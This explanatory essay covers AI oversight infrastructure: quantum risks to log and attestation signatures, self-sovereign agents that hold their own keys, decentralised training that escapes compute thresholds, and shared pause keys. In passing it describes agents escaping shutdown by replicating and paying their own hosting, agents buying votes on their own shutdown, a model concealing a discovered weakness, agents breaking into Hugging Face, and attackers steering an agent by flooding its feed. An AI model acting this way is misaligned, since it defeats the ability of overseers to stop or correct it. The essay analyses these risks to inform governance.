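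*How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a quantum emergency* (Buterin, 2024) proposed a way to return Ethereum accounts to their owners after an attack had begun. Users would agree to undo the blocks added since the thefts started and to stop accepting ordinary signatures. Most wallets compute their secret keys by hashing a longer secret, usually a list of words that the owner has written down. A thief who worked out the secret key from the public key still wouldn't know the words, because finding them would require reversing a hash. The owner could therefore recover the account by using a hash-based zero-knowledge proof to show that they know the words. Buterin expected few users to lose money. But the plan requires people to notice the thefts quickly and to accept a more drastic hard fork than the one in 2016, which left the old blocks in place.

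### What this means for overseeing AI

Keeping AI records off a blockchain doesn't avoid the problem, because transparency logs, chip attestations and AI agents' identities also depend on signatures. Website certificate logs mostly use P-256, a 256-bit curve, and so do attestations from Intel's server chips. AMD's and NVIDIA's attestations use P-384, which the NSA still accepts as a stopgap. If Valsorda is right, some of this evidence is much weaker than the rest, although all of it would fail against a large quantum computer.

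Someone who could forge the signatures of a log's operator and its witnesses could publish a false history of what an AI agent did, as could someone who stole their keys. A root already on Bitcoin would still expose the fraud, because its date depends on hashes and proof of work rather than signatures. This is a better reason to put an occasional root on a public blockchain than most that advocates give.

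Attestations are harder to rescue. The TEE.fail attack required tampering with a machine to get its keys, but someone who could break the curve might forge attestations from anywhere, using only public certificates. Giving chips new keys may also require new hardware. Hurst advises buyers to ask suppliers now, before signing a contract, whether a device can change the algorithm it uses to check its own software or whether the board would have to be replaced. He also points out that adding a new, secure certificate doesn't protect customers who still trust the old one.

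AI developers may also learn of weaknesses before the public does, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with these weaknesses. Logs and attestations are supposed to provide evidence about such companies, but a developer that could secretly forge signatures could also forge evidence of its own good conduct. Nothing suggests that either company did so, and both reported their findings to the government and restricted access to them. Still, oversight that is meant to work without trusting a developer can't depend on the developer to disclose what its models find. A misaligned model might also discover a weakness and conceal it, though there is no public evidence that any model has.

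The best reply to these worries is that people can replace cryptography, as they have before. In 2017, browsers stopped accepting certificates that used SHA-1, an older hash function, after years of warnings about its weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and Hurst welcomes AI-assisted mathematics because it can show which assumptions deserve confidence. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

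A transparency log is fairly easy to move to a new signature algorithm. The operator and witnesses sign the latest root with it, and because the root covers the whole tree, those few signatures protect every earlier entry. They have to do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, and readers have to stop accepting the old keys afterwards. Switching algorithms does not protect secrets that have already leaked, such as confidential prompts that an eavesdropper recorded in encrypted form and can decrypt years later.

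Operators can also prepare for a weakness that nobody has announced by signing each checkpoint twice, once with ML-DSA, which is lattice-based, and once with a hash-based scheme. A forger would then have to break both. The extra signatures would add several kilobytes to each checkpoint, which is negligible for a log that publishes one every hour but would be a serious burden for Bitcoin, where every payment carries its own signature.

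## Whether AI systems that nobody can switch off are safer

Bitcoin has no central authority that could order its users to freeze a dissident's savings. This is a problem in an emergency, when nobody can order them to adopt a new signature scheme. Some developers want to give AI systems the same independence by running them on networks that no company or government controls. A corrupt owner couldn't turn such a system against its users, but nobody could correct it or switch it off if it began to do harm.

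### The case for taking control away from owners

Only a few companies can afford to build the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Governments can also decide who gets to use these models. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it at first gave access to only about 20 organisations, all cleared by the US government (Jones, 2026, *Chat GPT-5.6 Launches Under Government Watch*).

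Whoever runs a model can change its behaviour without telling its users. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the change was clumsy. An instruction to slightly favour one election candidate might have gone unnoticed for months.

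Buterin worries that a small lead in AI could become permanent. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every developer's AI improves exponentially, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose each developer's growth rate is proportional to its current capability, and one of them starts 10% ahead. By the time the follower has grown tenfold, the leader has grown a hundredfold and is eleven times as capable. In the worst case Buterin describes, a single discovery lets one developer find all the other improvements before anyone else does.

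His answer is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he proposed in 2023. It favours technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them. A one-day summit on the idea covered subjects including biological defence, decentralised AI and physical resilience, according to Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

Buterin debated this with Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic, in a podcast released in March 2026 and re-aired in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Verdon, who writes online as Beff Jezos, is the best-known advocate of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The episode's description, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), sums up e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward". They discussed whether anyone can steer the acceleration and whether slowing it down would be realistic or desirable. Verdon has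 long argued that restrictions on AI concentrate power in whoever administers them. Buterin shares his fear of concentrated power but also fears losing control of the AI.

The risk of secret changes doesn't by itself justify building a system that nobody can change, because a public log can make those changes visible while the owner keeps control. Apple, for example, publicly logs the software its AI servers may run, and it can still switch the servers off. Removing the owner's control also protects users from an owner who openly abuses power or obeys a government that does, which a log can't do.

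### Agents that hold their own keys

An AI agent normally depends on an owner who pays for its computer, holds its passwords and can stop it at any time. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes "self-sovereign" agents that take over the owner's role. The agent's program runs in a trusted execution environment and keeps its secret keys there, so even the developer can't read them. The keys control a cryptocurrency wallet and sometimes a social media account. The agent pays for its own hosting from the wallet. Unless the developer built in a way to intervene, they have no more control over the running agent than anyone else.

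Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had experience with such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. The main attraction was not having to trust a person. A developer who holds an agent's keys can sell all its tokens and disappear, but an agent that holds its own keys supposedly won't. One developer said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do", which is hard to reconcile with research the paper cites on deceptive language models.

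Protected hardware takes control away from the agent's developer but not from the machine's owner, who can still unplug it. To survive that, the agent needs copies on other machines and money to pay for them. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for this in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. The agent's expected income must at least cover its costs, including the model, rented computers, transaction fees and repeated work. It must also start new copies faster than other people shut the old ones down.

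The first condition is hard to meet. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with that income running that model would have about $32 a week left for everything else. In a 2025 test they cite, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now. But Xia and colleagues found in May 2026 that fully autonomous, self-funding agents were still among the rarest designs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent if its operator can still shut down the model or the servers.

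Truth Terminal, the best-known early example, depended on people more than its reputation suggests. The artist Andy Ayrey launched the chatbot on Twitter in June 2024. It asked for and received $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and a token its fans created reached a total value of about $1 billion later that year. Ayrey considered putting its assets into a charitable trust with a board to guide it. Hu and colleagues note that such a plan needs a cooperative creator, and that anyone can launch an agent without one.

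Spore.fun, a later experiment, let agents in protected hardware issue their own tokens and create new agents. Attackers flooded one agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent treated it as its own. The developers had included a kill switch that stopped an agent if its market value fell for two weeks. This rule would remove unpopular agents but not necessarily harmful ones, since an agent that ran a successful fraud would keep its value.

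Most of these agents still use services that somebody can withdraw. One developer told Hu and colleagues that they "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (access to outside software). The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 could also be switched off. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, AI policy writer Dean W. Ball calls them rogue but not sovereign, noting that their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers and that the agents didn't try to copy the weights elsewhere.

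Ball thinks sovereign agents are inevitable, and says some well-resourced people have told him they intend to release swarms of them deliberately. He opposes a complete ban because it would push agents that could earn money legally into crime. He would give agents permanent identifiers so that businesses could refuse to deal with the criminal ones. His plan relies on much the same companies that would have to enforce a ban, such as cloud providers. If they can recognise and refuse a blacklisted agent, they can also refuse one that has no responsible owner. Neither policy would work against an agent whose hosts ignored the law.

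### Training a model without a data centre

An agent without an owner still needs a model. It can use published weights, but the best open models come from companies with large data centres. Training models over the internet would remove the dependence on these companies, and blockchain projects have paid people to take part in such training.

The main obstacle is slow connections. In ordinary training, the machines exchange updates to the weights after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

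In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe how they reduced the traffic between participants enough to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Each participant trained its own copy for 30 steps and then calculated how far each weight had moved. It divided these numbers into groups of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each group, rounded to 2 bits. Each number also needed 12 bits to give its position, so a group took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, 146 times less than the 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits needed to send every number at full precision. Since the participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. Each participant carried most of the unsent changes into the next round.

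The finished model scored 67.1% on the MMLU test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. More than 70 participants contributed, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Anyone could join, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A validator chose whose updates to use in each round, and the updates travelled through Cloudflare's storage. According to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, which describes a run by the same project, the validator with the largest stake, or the most trusted one, also keeps the saved copies that latecomers need. Pressure on the validator or on Cloudflare could probably have interrupted the training, even though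 nobody owned all the machines.

*Agora (2026)* describes a training run on much cheaper hardware. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Each device held only part of the model. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet the network achieved 63% of a data centre's efficiency.

The number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold Epoch AI uses in its forecasts.

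| Training run | Operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agora's 8.6-billion-parameter model, July 2026 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 390 times below |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times below |
| Grok 4, trained in data centres, 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | 50 times above |

Covenant-72B, the largest documented training run over the internet, used about a thousandth of the computation of a leading model from the year before. Epoch AI found that the computation used in internet runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years, and Epoch AI estimates five and a half. But it doubts that the networks can attract enough hardware to keep up the pace, and doesn't expect them to catch up this decade. BlockEden.xyz reported in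 April that the network behind Covenant-72B planned to train a model with a trillion parameters.

Training runs over the internet are much closer to a fixed legal threshold than to the frontier. One more year of 20-fold growth would bring such a run almost to the EU's threshold. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had enough computing power to perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, according to Epoch AI. An equally large network for AI could train a model above the threshold without a large data centre for inspectors to visit.

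Advocates and critics of decentralised training agree that it would weaken regulation that relies on computing power being concentrated. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents it as a direct attack on that concentration. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns of losing the ability to detect a training run and shut it down. A developer might also split a run among several cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, could have been divided into 58 pieces of 10^22 operations each.

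Large companies may also spread their training over several sites, because few places can supply enough electricity for a single data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* discusses sites with a few hundred megawatts each. Inspectors could still find buildings of that size, but they would have to add up the computing at all of them. Monitoring data centres should therefore keep working for the strongest models for some years. It will work less well for weaker models that still exceed a fixed computing threshold, and these may become dangerous as training methods improve.

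### Pause keys, delays and votes

One compromise is to let a group stop an agent without giving any one person that power. A developer told Hu and colleagues that his hosting system lets clients put an agent's updates under the control of a single key, several people's keys or a vote of token holders. *TRUST* (2026) proposes that agents get approval from a network of auditors before sensitive operations, but not for routine work.

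Choosing how many keys a pause requires involves a trade-off. Suppose seven people hold keys, and each has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour. If any two can pause the agent, the chance of stopping it in time is 99.96%. That chance falls to 97% if four must agree and to 58% if six must agree. But a rule that lets two people stop the agent also lets a government stop it by pressuring two people.

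Shared pauses have worked. In May 2025 thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The validators who run Sui refused to process the thieves' transactions, which froze about $160 million. The validators and people who had staked Sui's currency then voted overwhelmingly to recover the money. But sharing keys has failed when the keyholders weren't independent. The Ronin bridge, which lost more than $600 million in March 2022, required five of nine keys, but one company held four and still had access to a fifth. In the Bybit theft of 2025, several people approved the transfer that led to the loss because the thieves had tampered with the web page they all used to check it.

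Delaying changes gives users time to object or withdraw their money, but it also delays repairs. In September 2021, an update to Compound, a lending application, began paying some users far too much. Any correction needed a vote and a waiting period, which together took about a week, and tens of millions of dollars went to the wrong people in the meantime. A pause should therefore take effect immediately, and only changes to the agent's code or purpose should be delayed.

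Votes by token holders have a poor record as a safeguard because turnout is low and a few holders own most of the tokens. Holders of only about 5.5% of all ether took part in the informal vote before Ethereum's 2016 fork. The analytics company Chainalysis found in 2022 that in several major organisations governed by tokens, fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the votes. In July 2024 a group of large holders proposed moving about $24 million of Compound's tokens into the group's own fund. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, so the holders of about 7% of Compound's 10 million tokens were enough to win. The group dropped the plan only after negotiations.

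Someone can also win a vote with money they hold for only a few seconds. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain more than two thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, and approved a transfer of the project's funds. The proposal had been public for a day, as the rules required, but nobody had stopped it. An AI agent with enough money could also buy votes, including votes on whether to switch it off.

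Low turnout does less harm if the agent stops unless its keyholders regularly renew its permission, because lost keys and apathy then stop it. Buterin proposed a similar rule for chips in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Industrial-scale AI hardware would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would serve every chip, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured company. In an emergency, withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. But any one of the bodies could also withhold its signature to extract concessions. The rule also wouldn't cover the consumer chips that trained Agora's model.

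A model that nobody can run alone might also have a collective off switch. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) develops ways to train and use a model without assembling all its weights in one place. Such a model would stop working if enough participants left, but they would have to agree that it was dangerous and might have to give up income.

### Misuse or loss of control

Supporters and opponents of unstoppable AI can agree on how these mechanisms work and still disagree about which danger is greater. Some mainly fear that a company or government will use obedient AI to seize power, and they see the off switch as part of the danger because its holder can disable systems that other people depend on. Others mainly fear that AI systems will pursue harmful aims of their own, and they see the switch as the last protection. Buterin takes both fears seriously. In a talk that Hu and colleagues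 analysed, he described his preferred arrangement as "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", which leaves open how many people should have control.

The two sides have less to disagree about if the power to stop a system is separate from the power to redirect it. Halting a dangerous agent doesn't require the power to change its instructions, which is the power that was used on Grok. A small group could therefore be allowed to pause an agent, while changing it would require wide agreement and public notice. This doesn't settle every case, because a government that can pause an agent that sends money to dissidents can cut off their funds.

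Removing the off switch also does little at present to prevent a seizure of power. A company trying to seize power would have far stronger models than those trained by networks over the internet, and its lead would widen if Buterin is right about faster-than-exponential growth. People can gain independence from such a company by running open-weight models on their own computers, as Buterin does. Power is then spread among many owners, each of whom can switch off their own copy. An agent with no owner gives its users little extra independence, and they can't switch it off.

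A developer who releases an agent with a shared off switch can arrange for the keyholders to give up the switch later, once the agent has proved reliable, but nobody can add an off switch to an agent that is already running beyond everyone's control.
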